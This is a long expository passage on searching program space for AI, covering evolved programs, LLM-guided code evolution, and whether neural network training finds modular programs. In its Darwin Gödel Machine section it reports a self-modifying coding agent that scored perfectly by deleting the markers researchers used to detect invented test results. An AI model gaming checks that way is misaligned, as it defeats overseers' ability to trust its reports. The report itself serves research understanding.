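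In *Program Representation for General Intelligence*, Looks and Goertzel aim to make differences in programs' text correspond more closely to differences in their behaviour. Looks had already shown that a normal form does this for formulas built from AND, OR and NOT. He and Goertzel think more complex programs will also require strong assumptions about which problems the searcher is likely to face.

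Simplification can't create a new ability, because it leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. To build something more complex, a searcher often has to rearrange the code first, for example by turning part of it into a function that later changes can extend. The number of possible rearrangements grows very quickly with the program's size. Looks and Goertzel therefore suggested that any AI that writes complex programs needs a sense of which rearrangements are promising, either learned or built in. In 2008 nobody had a good way to provide either for programs in general.

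### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues built as little as they could into AutoML-Zero. Each program has three parts. *Setup* fills a small memory with starting values, *Predict* produces an answer for one example, and *Learn* changes the memory after the program sees the correct answer. The available operations include multiplying a number by a vector (a list of numbers) and drawing a random number. They don't include derivatives or anything specific to machine learning.

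To measure how rare good programs are, the researchers made the space easier to search. They allowed only operations that a known solution needed and fixed the number of instructions in each part of a program. Even on the simplest task, learning a weighted sum of eight inputs, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a standard hand-written learning method. Evolution found such programs five times as often as random sampling, even though the researchers counted at most one success from each evolutionary run.

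Evolution's advantage over random drawing grew as the tasks got harder. When a small neural network generated the data, evolution found a solution and random drawing did not. If the score depended on a single network, evolution wrote that network's weights into the program. This no longer worked with as many as 100 different networks to learn, and evolution found a program that learned the weights by gradient descent. Evolution had rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network should change.

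The researchers then removed the extra restrictions and evolved programs that distinguish between two kinds of small image, starting from empty programs. They tested the best one on full-sized images from the original collection and on three other collections:

| Images | Simple linear method | Two-layer neural network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
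| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

The experiment used 10,000 processes, and runs generally lasted five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second for each process, that comes to between 9 and 43 trillion programs tested. Drawing a trillion times as many programs at random would still have had little chance of producing the whole program at once. Evolution found it because many partial versions, which the researchers call stepping stones, also improved the score.

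Experts already knew all the main techniques in the best program. It added noise to its inputs, scaled each adjustment to a standard size and combined weights from different stages of training. Evolution also produced techniques that suited particular conditions. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that added noise inside the network, compared with none of 30 runs with 800 examples. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs produced programs that made smaller adjustments as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer.

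The system had no human code to copy, so programmers' habits can't fully explain why it found the same ideas as people. Those ideas seem to suit the tasks. But Real and colleagues chose the operations and divided each program into three parts, which made some ideas easier to find than others.

The results also bear on Wolfram's view that evolved programs have few parts anyone can understand. The raw code was hard to read, but some parts were understandable and reusable. To find them, the researchers removed redundant instructions and looked for pieces of code that recurred in independent runs. They then deleted these pieces to see whether performance fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose. Other parts were tangled together. For instance, a program might set its learning rate to the product of a vector with itself because this happened to be a good value for the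 tasks it had evolved on. Someone then had to find that line and replace it with a separate number before the program could work well on other tasks.

AutoML-Zero programs also had no loops and couldn't define functions. The layers of a neural network need nearly the same code, but evolution would have had to discover that code separately for each layer. The researchers expected loops or functions to make networks with several layers easier to find.

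### Language models as a source of edits

AutoML-Zero mutated programs at random. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, asked a language model to write new versions of promising programs. *The Little Scientist* (2026) explains that the model altered short pieces of code and FunSearch gave each result a single numerical score. FunSearch kept several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success couldn't take over the search. It periodically emptied the worst islands and restarted them with programs from the better ones.

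One of FunSearch's tasks was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line (lines can wrap around the edges of the grid). In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that constructs one with 512.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also combines language models with automatic scoring, but it can edit entire codebases in several programming languages and optimize for more than one goal at a time. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49.

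By 2026 this kind of search was a commercial product. *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线* ("Google's AlphaEvolve officially launches"; Zhong, 2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can choose a piece of code, set limits on its speed and memory use, and get an improved version within hours. The price depends on the size of the task and the length of the search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes how teams of AI agents can improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that the code does what it should, so a candidate can't pass just by doing well on a few lucky tests.

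### One loop, step by step

These systems share a basic design, a loop that *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) divides into a prompt generator, a solution generator, an evaluator and a solution selector. The paper applies this design to problems such as scheduling database transactions.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses an especially simple version, a single Python script. The problem is to arrange circles in a container as efficiently as possible without overlaps. A website called Packomania lists the best known arrangements. The search goes roughly as follows:

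1. It starts with a fairly simple program that looks for good packings. This program tries many starting arrangements and moves the circles to reduce overlaps. It also calculates the best possible sizes for the circles. It is the first "champion".
2. The script calls a language model once and asks for a changed version of the champion.
3. It runs the new version on the packing problems.
4. A separate piece of code checks that the packings are valid and compares them with the current records from Packomania.
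5. If the new version does better, it becomes the champion. The script records what happened and returns to step 2, unless progress has stopped.

This search broke ten records for a total of $28. It had no islands and no database of earlier programs.

The model's edits are also very different from AutoML-Zero's. An edit can change a number, but it can also introduce a new way to move the circles or a better starting arrangement. Either of these may require dozens of instructions to change together. A blind search would face a large coupling width, but the model may produce the whole change as one fairly likely edit.

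The model accounts for only part of this success. The first champion already contained good methods from decades of optimisation research, and much of the work of finding each packing is ordinary numerical calculation.

### How much the model contributes

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) is in effect an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. It removes evolution and keeps the language model. It tests two simple methods, one that asks the model for many programs independently and one that asks for them in sequence, so that later requests can build on earlier results. The tests cover mathematical bounds, heuristics for optimisation problems, machine learning competitions and the design of scaffolds (the code that lets a language model act as an agent). In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched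 or beat a specially built evolutionary system with the same budget.

This comparison slightly favours the simple methods because it takes the better of the two. But if the results depended mostly on evolution, removing nearly all of it should have made them much worse.

Guided search can do better than random drawing when the candidates don't come from a language model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a score-guided search with random drawing from the same set of programs. Both methods consider only programs in which each operation receives a type of data it can accept. On 109 test examples, 45% of the programs found by the guided search got at least 70% of the answers right, compared with 2% of the randomly drawn programs. According to the paper, the guided search reached a different part of the space rather than just finding the same programs sooner.

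Score guidance made a big difference when the candidates were only required to be legal programs, but little difference when a language model had written them, probably because the model's training had already excluded most of the bad candidates. This evidence is indirect, since the two papers studied different tasks. A better test would be to run the same search on the same problem twice, once with a model's edits and once with blind ones.

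The costs support the same conclusion. At one cent per model call, $28 would have paid for 2,800 candidates, whereas AutoML-Zero tested trillions. But AutoML-Zero started with empty programs and the circle-packing search started with a working solver, and these different starting points account for an unknown part of the gap.

Some researchers have improved on basic evolution by using more of the model's knowledge. *SeaEvo* (2026) stores a plain-language description of each program's strategy, groups similar strategies and steers the search away from those already explored thoroughly. Adding this to existing evolutionary systems improved their results in most settings. *The Little Scientist* gives the model feedback about why a program did badly, in addition to its score. This makes each test more informative, but the tests must run one after another, while ordinary evolution can run thousands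 at once.

A method that outperforms another evolutionary system may still do no better than asking the language model more often. Methods with long prompts also make the model read more text for each program they test. The title of *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) states a sensible remedy, which is to let the model read and write the same amount of text under every method.

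### Near existing programs

Language models can pick out promising changes to a program, an ability that Looks and Goertzel thought a program searcher would need. They learned it mainly from code written by people, whose predictability Hindle and others had measured. Small changes were often meaningful in AM because Lisp happened to suit mathematics, and Lenat spent years redesigning the language to get the same effect in EURISKO. A language model can suggest meaningful changes in any subject for which it was trained on enough code, without anyone redesigning the language.

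*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) argues that even when language models write the programs, there is still no clear way to order them so that neighbours are alike. Its method therefore searches among concepts, tracking which ones appear more often in good programs than in bad ones.

One objection is that a search guided by human code can find only programs that resemble human code. The success of plain sampling supports this. If a few thousand independent requests are enough to find a good program, the model must already have assigned a fairly high probability to that program or to others as good. The search then does little more than select the best of the model's ordinary outputs.

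A program can resemble existing programs and still produce something completely new. For example, a familiar kind of solver with one good modification may find a packing that no one has seen. So although nobody had a cap set of 512 points or those ten packings before, these discoveries don't refute the objection. They show that there were valuable results near existing code, but they don't show that the search can travel far from it.

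Lenat's experience suggests another reason for caution. He thought that new concepts lie "near the surface" of every field, but that people had explored some fields much more thoroughly than others, so he advised choosing a subject that few had explored. Ten records may have cost $28 partly because few people had worked hard on those packings. The matrix result is harder to explain this way, because mathematicians had been trying to reduce the number of multiplications for more than 50 years.

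How far such a search can go depends largely on the coupling width. If each useful change raises the score on its own, the search can collect the changes one by one and reach a program that the model would almost never write in a single attempt. A language model can make each step larger, but the search still has to proceed in steps.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applied this kind of search to AI itself. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model with code that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, including some that did worse, because any of them might lead to a better one. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The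 system did less well without the archive, or when it couldn't improve the part that makes the changes.

It also ran into the problem Lenat had with H59. The researchers wanted to stop the agent from inventing the results of tests it had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only the code around its language model. For example, it found better ways to view and edit files and to choose among several attempted solutions. Most of the agent's ability came from the model's weights, which the model's developers had found by training and which stayed fixed throughout the search.

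## Whether training a neural network is a search for programs

The weights that stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine came from training, as do those of all the leading AI systems. In a literal sense, training is a search of program space, because a network's weights act as its program. This does not settle whether the programs training finds have parts and steps a programmer would recognise, or why training finds good programs so much faster than random sampling would.

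### Following the slope

Gradient descent usually starts from random weights and measures the network's error on some training examples. For every weight, it calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Training repeats this measurement and adjustment many thousands of times.

Ordinary code has no such direction. A weight can go from 0.50 to 0.51 and change the error slightly, but you can't change "less than" one percent of the way towards "greater than" and see whether the program sorts slightly better. Backpropagation, the method AutoML-Zero rediscovered, calculates the slopes for all the weights in about the time it takes to run the network a few times, whereas testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion tests. Because training changes all the weights together, a large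 coupling width isn't necessarily an obstacle, as long as a small step in the right direction already helps a little.

On some tasks, a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of five particular bits are 1, and the network has to discover which five of its 100 inputs matter. Any four of them carry no information about the answer, so finding four is no better than finding none. The number of steps a network needs for such a task grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of inputs and k the number that matter, which is about 10^10 for five bits out of 100 and 10^20 for ten. Someone who knew the rule had this form could find the bits with ordinary algebra from a little over a hundred examples, much as in Silva's puzzle with the hidden binary digits.

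### Furman's hypothesis

In 2026 the researcher Zach Furman argued that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis. By this he means a search for simple programs, built from parts, that explain the data. He says the idea is already common among researchers at the leading AI companies, but that hardly anyone had written down the evidence in one place.

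Furman's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s. You draw programs by coin flips, as Hutter's machine does, discard those that contradict the data, and combine the predictions of the rest. Short programs come up more often, so they have more influence. In the long run this predicts almost as well as any computable method, but no computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximations take exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent finds similar programs in a completely different way, with much less computation.

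He uses "program" for a solution that combines many simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs, as opposed to a table that lists the answer to every possible question. He compares a network to a chip with a grid of components that an engineer can connect in different ways. The grid is the same for every task, and training determines the connections. Two networks can therefore give identical answers while running different programs, and they may respond very differently to further training.

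The hypothesis would be trivial without a restriction like this, because every network is a program. Furman doesn't count fitting a polynomial as program synthesis, for example, since whoever chose the polynomial had already decided the form of the answer. The best evidence for his stronger claim comes from looking inside trained networks.

### Adding on a clock

In arithmetic modulo 113, numbers wrap around after 112, as hours do after 12. So 50 + 80 is 130, which wraps around to 17. Suppose you train a small network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with their answers, and test it on the rest.

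The network soon gets every training pair right but does very badly on the others, so it has apparently memorised the answers. If training continues long enough, it suddenly starts to get the unseen pairs right too. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delayed jump and named it grokking. In a later experiment with division modulo 97, a network fitted its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to master the rest.

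Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network that adds in this way is doing. Its method has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network uses several frequencies at once.
2. Combine the two angles with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of their sum.
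3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), add up the scores for all the frequencies, and choose the answer with the highest total.

At frequency 1, the number 50 is an angle of 159.3 degrees and 80 is 254.9 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. The correct answer, 17, scores 1, but its neighbour 18 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make 18 score higher. At frequency 30, 17 still scores 1, but 18 scores about −0.1. Adding the scores from a few frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

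Nanda and colleagues found this trigonometric algorithm in the weights and confirmed it by removing parts of the computation and checking how the answers changed. They also found that the jump in performance on unseen pairs is less sudden than it looks. The network first memorises answers, then gradually builds the algorithm alongside them, and finally removes the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), performance jumps only in this last phase because the memorised answers had been interfering with the algorithm.

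The training data contained only sums and their answers, with no trigonometry. The algorithm fit those answers no better than the memorised table had. Furman attributes the switch to weight decay, a common addition that pushes weights towards zero during training and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, so it can't be the only cause.

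The result is a clear exception to Wolfram's view that training picks out complicated processes with no mechanism anyone could describe. This network has a mechanism that someone could copy into another program.

### Other tasks and other algorithms

The delayed jump alone is weak evidence that a network has found an algorithm. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports the same delay in several other kinds of statistical model, including linear regression, and suggests that it may occur wherever a search balances error against complexity. The evidence for an algorithm in the addition network comes from its weights.

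Networks trained on the same task also don't always learn the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for addition. One team had extended the idea of adding angles to networks that learn to combine shuffles of a set of objects, but another team then trained networks under identical conditions and found different circuits.

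*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the emergence of the frequencies to a lottery. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a theory in which frequencies compete within each unit of the network, and the outcome depends on how strong each one is in the random starting weights. It proves that a single unit trained on its own does not always settle on one frequency, so even for addition, training doesn't guarantee the version of the algorithm with one frequency per unit.

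*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime do so by converting multiplication into addition. Researchers had earlier found nearly all frequencies in these networks, which suggested a method that was harder to interpret. But they had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

In a smaller example, modulo 7, the number 2 can be written as 3^2 and 6 as 3^3, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents multiplies the two numbers and gives 3^5, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6 = 12. The network adds the exponents using angles, the same way the addition network adds its inputs.

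### Shared parts in larger networks

Some of the earliest detailed evidence of reuse came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between its layers. Early units responded to edges and simple textures, later ones to curves, and still later ones to wheels, windows and eyes. A unit that detected cars received strong connections from units that detected wheels, windows and car bodies. The network used the same edge detectors to recognise wheels, faces and buildings, rather than separate ones for each category.

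Networks with different designs, trained on the same images, also often develop internal representations that a simple linear formula can translate into one another. Furman takes this as a sign that they have found similar programs. He acknowledges that the similarity may come partly from the training method, since nearly all of the networks learned by gradient descent.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that when large language models do arithmetic, researchers have found the same kind of wave pattern in them as in the addition network. These models learned from ordinary text rather than tables of sums.

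*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) asks whether language models represent every text as a combination of features from a fixed stock. One feature might mean that a text mentions cats, and another that it involves algebraic geometry. A model represents a text as a long list of numbers, f(x). The hypothesis is that

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where each a is a fixed direction and each z gives the strength of one feature in the text x. The paper proves that, under a natural formal version of the hypothesis, there is only one way to split the representations up like this. It then tests the theory's predictions on two large models that turn text into such lists, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and calls the results promising.

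These features resemble Chollet's "atoms of meaning". Chollet doesn't explain how to count the atoms, but someone could in principle do so if there is only one correct way to divide representations into features. However, a list of features is more like a program's variables than its instructions, because it leaves out what the network does with the features.

### Functions of a few variables

Furman also wants to explain how a network of practical size can represent such complicated functions. A function that takes a million-pixel photograph has a million inputs. By a theorem from 1989, approximating an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε takes at least roughly ε^(−d/r) adjustable numbers, where r measures how smooth the function is. The amount of adjustable numbers needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which mathematicians call the curse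 of dimensionality.

The learning theorist Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators argue that the functions people care about avoid this problem because they are compositionally sparse. *Position* (2025) defines a function as compositionally sparse if you can compute it by combining simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, and the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

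Suppose a function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. With eight inputs, that takes seven functions of two inputs each. The table shows roughly how many adjustable numbers each approach needs for an error of 0.1 when r is 1. The last column is too low because it leaves out the way small errors add up, but the true figures still grow only as a modest power of the number of inputs.

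| Inputs | Arbitrary smooth function | Tree of two-input functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 million | 700 |
| 64 | 10^64 | 6,300 |
| 1,024 | 10^1,024 | 102,300 |

A network with many layers can copy the tree, using early layers for the first pairs and later layers for the rest. Mathematicians have proved that for some functions of this kind, a network with too few layers would need exponentially many units.

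Poggio and Maia Fraser conjectured in 2024 that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, and the 2025 paper proves it. You can translate any efficient program into a circuit with a manageable number of logic gates, each of which takes only a few inputs.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) argues that the path of an object under the gravity of many others is a counterexample, because it doesn't come from a few functions that each depend on a few inputs. But Poggio's definition allows many functions. A program that simulates the motion fits the definition because it calculates the pull between two objects at a time and adds up the results.

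A more serious limitation is that the theorem also covers pseudorandom functions. They are compositionally sparse because they can be computed efficiently, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn them from examples. Poggio's argument therefore explains how a network of reasonable size can contain a good program, but not how training finds one.

### Which solutions training prefers

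Large networks can also contain very bad programs. If you shuffle the labels on a collection of photographs, so that a picture of a cat is as likely to be labeled "truck" as "cat", a standard network can still learn every label. It then does no better than chance on new photographs, whereas the same network, trained the same way, does well when the labels are correct. Furman's explanation is that training tends to find simple programs, and that a simple program can fit the correct labels but not the shuffled ones.

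The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives one reason to expect such a preference. Many changes to a network's weights don't affect what it computes. For instance, if a unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value. The more of this freedom a solution leaves, the more settings of the weights produce it.

Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1, and its error has to be below 0.0001. If the error is the square of one weight and the other doesn't matter, 1 in 100 settings is good enough. If the error is the sum of both squares, only about 1 in 12,700 is. In general, the share of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ when you lower the permitted error ε. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

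If a learner weighs every setting of a network's parameters, a solution's share of the total weight falls roughly as n^(−λ), where n is the number of training examples and λ is the solution's coefficient. If two solutions fit 1,000 examples equally well and one's coefficient is lower by 2, it gets about a million times as much weight. A program that leaves much of the network unused tends to have a low coefficient, so this learner favours it without anyone having to define simplicity.

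*Programs as Singularities* (2025) connects the coefficient to the structure of programs, specifically Turing machines with noise in their instructions. A machine that corrects its own errors as it runs has a limited coefficient, because small faults in its code hardly affect the output. If a machine handles different parts of its input independently, the geometry around it should also reflect that. This agrees with Wolfram's later finding that solutions which survived small disturbances looked simple. Nobody has extended the analysis to large neural networks.

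The theory also describes an idealised learner rather than gradient descent. The idealised learner could eventually identify a pseudorandom function, because some setting of the weights contains the function's secret key, but gradient descent can't do so in any reasonable time if one-way functions exist. Furman suspects that gradient descent also favours settings with a lot of freedom, because the slope there is almost flat and it leaves them slowly. That might explain why it stays at simple solutions, but it doesn't explain why those solutions are good.

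### Good solutions near trained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how common good solutions are near weights that training has already found. They took language models trained on large amounts of text, added a small random number to each weight, and tested the result. They repeated this hundreds or thousands of times, starting from the original weights each time.

In models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the share of random weight changes that improved performance rose steadily with the size of the model. So many changes helped in the larger models that Gan and Isola call the region around their weights a thicket. Most of the improved models were specialists, better at one task but usually worse at others. Choosing each answer by a vote among the 50 best of up to 5,000 altered models mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount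 of computation.

Training had created this regularity. The same method achieved almost nothing with untrained networks, as you would expect from Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for randomly drawn weights. Gan and Isola also trained small networks to continue curves. After training on several kinds of curve, random changes to the weights produced many sensible continuations, including good ones for a straight line. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes could improve it very little.

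Some of the improvement is superficial. On a test of school mathematics, one model gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. They added a fixed random number to each word's score, tried 1,000 sets of such numbers, and took a vote among the answers produced with the best 50 sets. They also tested a vote among 50 ordinary answers from the original model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one model with 7 billion weights.

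| Test | Original model | 5,000 random changes to weights | 1,000 random changes to word scores | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from producing varied answers, keeping the better sources and taking a vote. These gains don't require useful structure near the trained weights, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule it out.

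*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested altered models individually. It tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models, kept the 20 that did best on one set of school mathematics problems, and tested those on another set. In 12 of the models, at least one change still helped, and on average about four of the 20 did. Helpful changes are thus much rarer than the voting results suggest, though still far more common than anywhere in the space of untrained networks.

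Gan and Isola found that the gains levelled off as they tried more changes. They think larger improvements may require searching outside the neighbourhood, where good solutions could again be extremely rare.

### Two skulls

The most striking evidence against Furman's view comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw the same image of a skull.

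One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images, each produced by a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The site showed a user 15 images at a time, the user picked the ones they liked, and the software mutated the networks behind them to produce the next 15. Networks started small and occasionally gained new units and connections. Users arrived at the skull this way without setting out to make one.

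Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. It succeeded almost perfectly. Since the input is just a position, they could also draw what each unit in both networks responds to.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the skull's eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the left and right sides don't match until the final layer. Changing any one weight only distorts the picture.

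Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one idea in several unconnected places, and entangled, because things that should be separate affect one another. They compare it to badly written software full of copied code and special cases. If large AI systems have representations like this, they have much less modularity and reuse than you would expect from Furman's hypothesis, even when their answers are good.

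They think the order of discovery matters. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so every later feature could build on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead fitted its network to the finished image from the start. Growing the networks gradually doesn't seem to be enough on its own, because in earlier experiments the same evolutionary method produced more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image than when people were choosing freely.

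One objection is that a tangled network may only look tangled, as the multiplication network did. Kumar and colleagues tried other ways of dividing up the network's activity and found the same disorder. But the comparison is rather unfair to gradient descent. The network was trained on the colour of every pixel in a single picture, so it had no unseen cases to get right and no benefit from representing the symmetry. The Picbreeder network descended from images that people had chosen, and people like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, and they suggest testing this.

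Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers three times out of three, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. It may have learned a single procedure for counting or just more special cases, and you can't tell which from its answers. They also cite a finding that the language model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that about 40 plus about 50 is about 92. That estimate isn't exact, so other parts of the network have to correct it, which makes this a mechanism with parts, though not the one children learn at school.

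*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) proposes a way to measure such fractures in image models. The method finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept in one group of images, then tests whether that direction also works in other groups. The score is the share of group pairs for which the direction does no better than a random baseline. A similar measurement in large language models would be better evidence than the three questions about poultry.

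Gradient descent can produce more regular internal structure when training favours it. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the skull comparison, trained one network to compress the internal activity of another, and penalised the other network when its activity was hard to compress. Networks that drew a butterfly became visibly more regular inside. On division modulo 97, the method cut the number of training steps before grokking by a factor of about 12 with weight decay and more than 100 without it. So a preference for regular internal structure can make the search much faster, at least on a small task where a neat solution exists.

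### What Furman leaves open

Furman admits that complete, readable results like the one for modular addition are very rare, and that researchers can usually explain only a small part of what happens in large language models. He argues that they may be looking at the wrong level. If you studied a computer running a video game one transistor at a time, you might find that the same transistor helps to keep score, draw a character and play a sound, and conclude that the machine had no organised program. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any network that looks disorganised could contain a program that nobody has learned to read.

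He names two further gaps. First, nobody has defined what it means for two settings of the weights to contain different programs. You can change one network into another by tiny steps, with no obvious point where one program ends and the next begins. Second, nobody has explained why following the slope so often leads to good programs, when every known way of directly carrying out something like Solomonoff induction takes exponential time. He is most confident about networks that learn from examples, and less confident about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

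His readers disagreed about how much the hypothesis adds. One suggested he speak of simple functions instead of simple programs, since how well a network handles new cases depends only on the answers it gives. Furman replied that gradient descent can act only on the network's current implementation. Two networks that give identical answers can have different gradients, so they can learn different things from further training. The skull networks are a good example of how much the implementation can matter.

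The same reader pointed out that a network's design and training data make a large difference in practice, which a general preference for simplicity doesn't explain. For instance, the designs that work best on images build in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. So people supply some of the knowledge that makes the search tractable, as they did in AutoML-Zero and OMNIS.

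Another reader, with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory, was surprised that anyone still needed persuading. He expected trained networks to be about as modular as living things or evolved programs, with many separate parts but also many odd connections between them. This description fits both the addition network and the skull better than either extreme does. To go further, someone would have to define the program inside a network precisely enough to measure its length, then check whether networks that do better on new cases contain shorter programs.

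## What evolution and brains show about building AI by search or by analogy

Before neural networks could write passable essays, the human brain was the only known intelligent program, and evolution was the only search known to have found one. Husfeldt and Häggström both accept this. Some people infer that engineers can repeat evolution's search or improve on it, and others that engineers can skip the search by copying the brain.

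### The argument from evolution

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air could fly long before people built aircraft, and aircraft then overtook them within a few decades. He thought brains were the same kind of proof for intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers later made a similar argument, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break into steps:

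1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably manage it before long.
5. So engineers will probably build human-level AI before long.

A second version replaces the claims about engineers' skill with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to run an evolutionary search as powerful as nature's.

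Moravec's case for step 3 resembles Simon's story of the watchmakers. Complex things are practical to design only in stages, by joining small assemblies into larger ones. Moravec argued that this is as true for evolution as for engineers, so matching evolution's designs can't be impossibly difficult.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that step 3 also needs evidence that people are good at finding clever solutions, and that evolution can't provide this evidence. Someone confident enough in people's ability to find them wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

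### A selection effect

Their main objection is to step 2. They describe one possible world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce intelligent species. In another, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one living planet in 10^1000 produces an intelligent species. In both worlds, everyone who looks into the history of their own species finds that evolution produced it, so we can't use that finding to tell which world we live in.

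Whether this objection succeeds depends on how you should reason from the fact that you exist, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all observers of some kind. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Finding that you are in the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is one half.

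Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't favour either of Shulman and Bostrom's two worlds. Under the self-indication assumption, it favours the easy one by a factor of 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, you should still be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on the easy one. The self-indication assumption therefore leads to a very strong conclusion about biology without any evidence from animals. It also implies that you should be certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, as long as you start by giving that idea a nonzero probability.

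### Octopuses and crows

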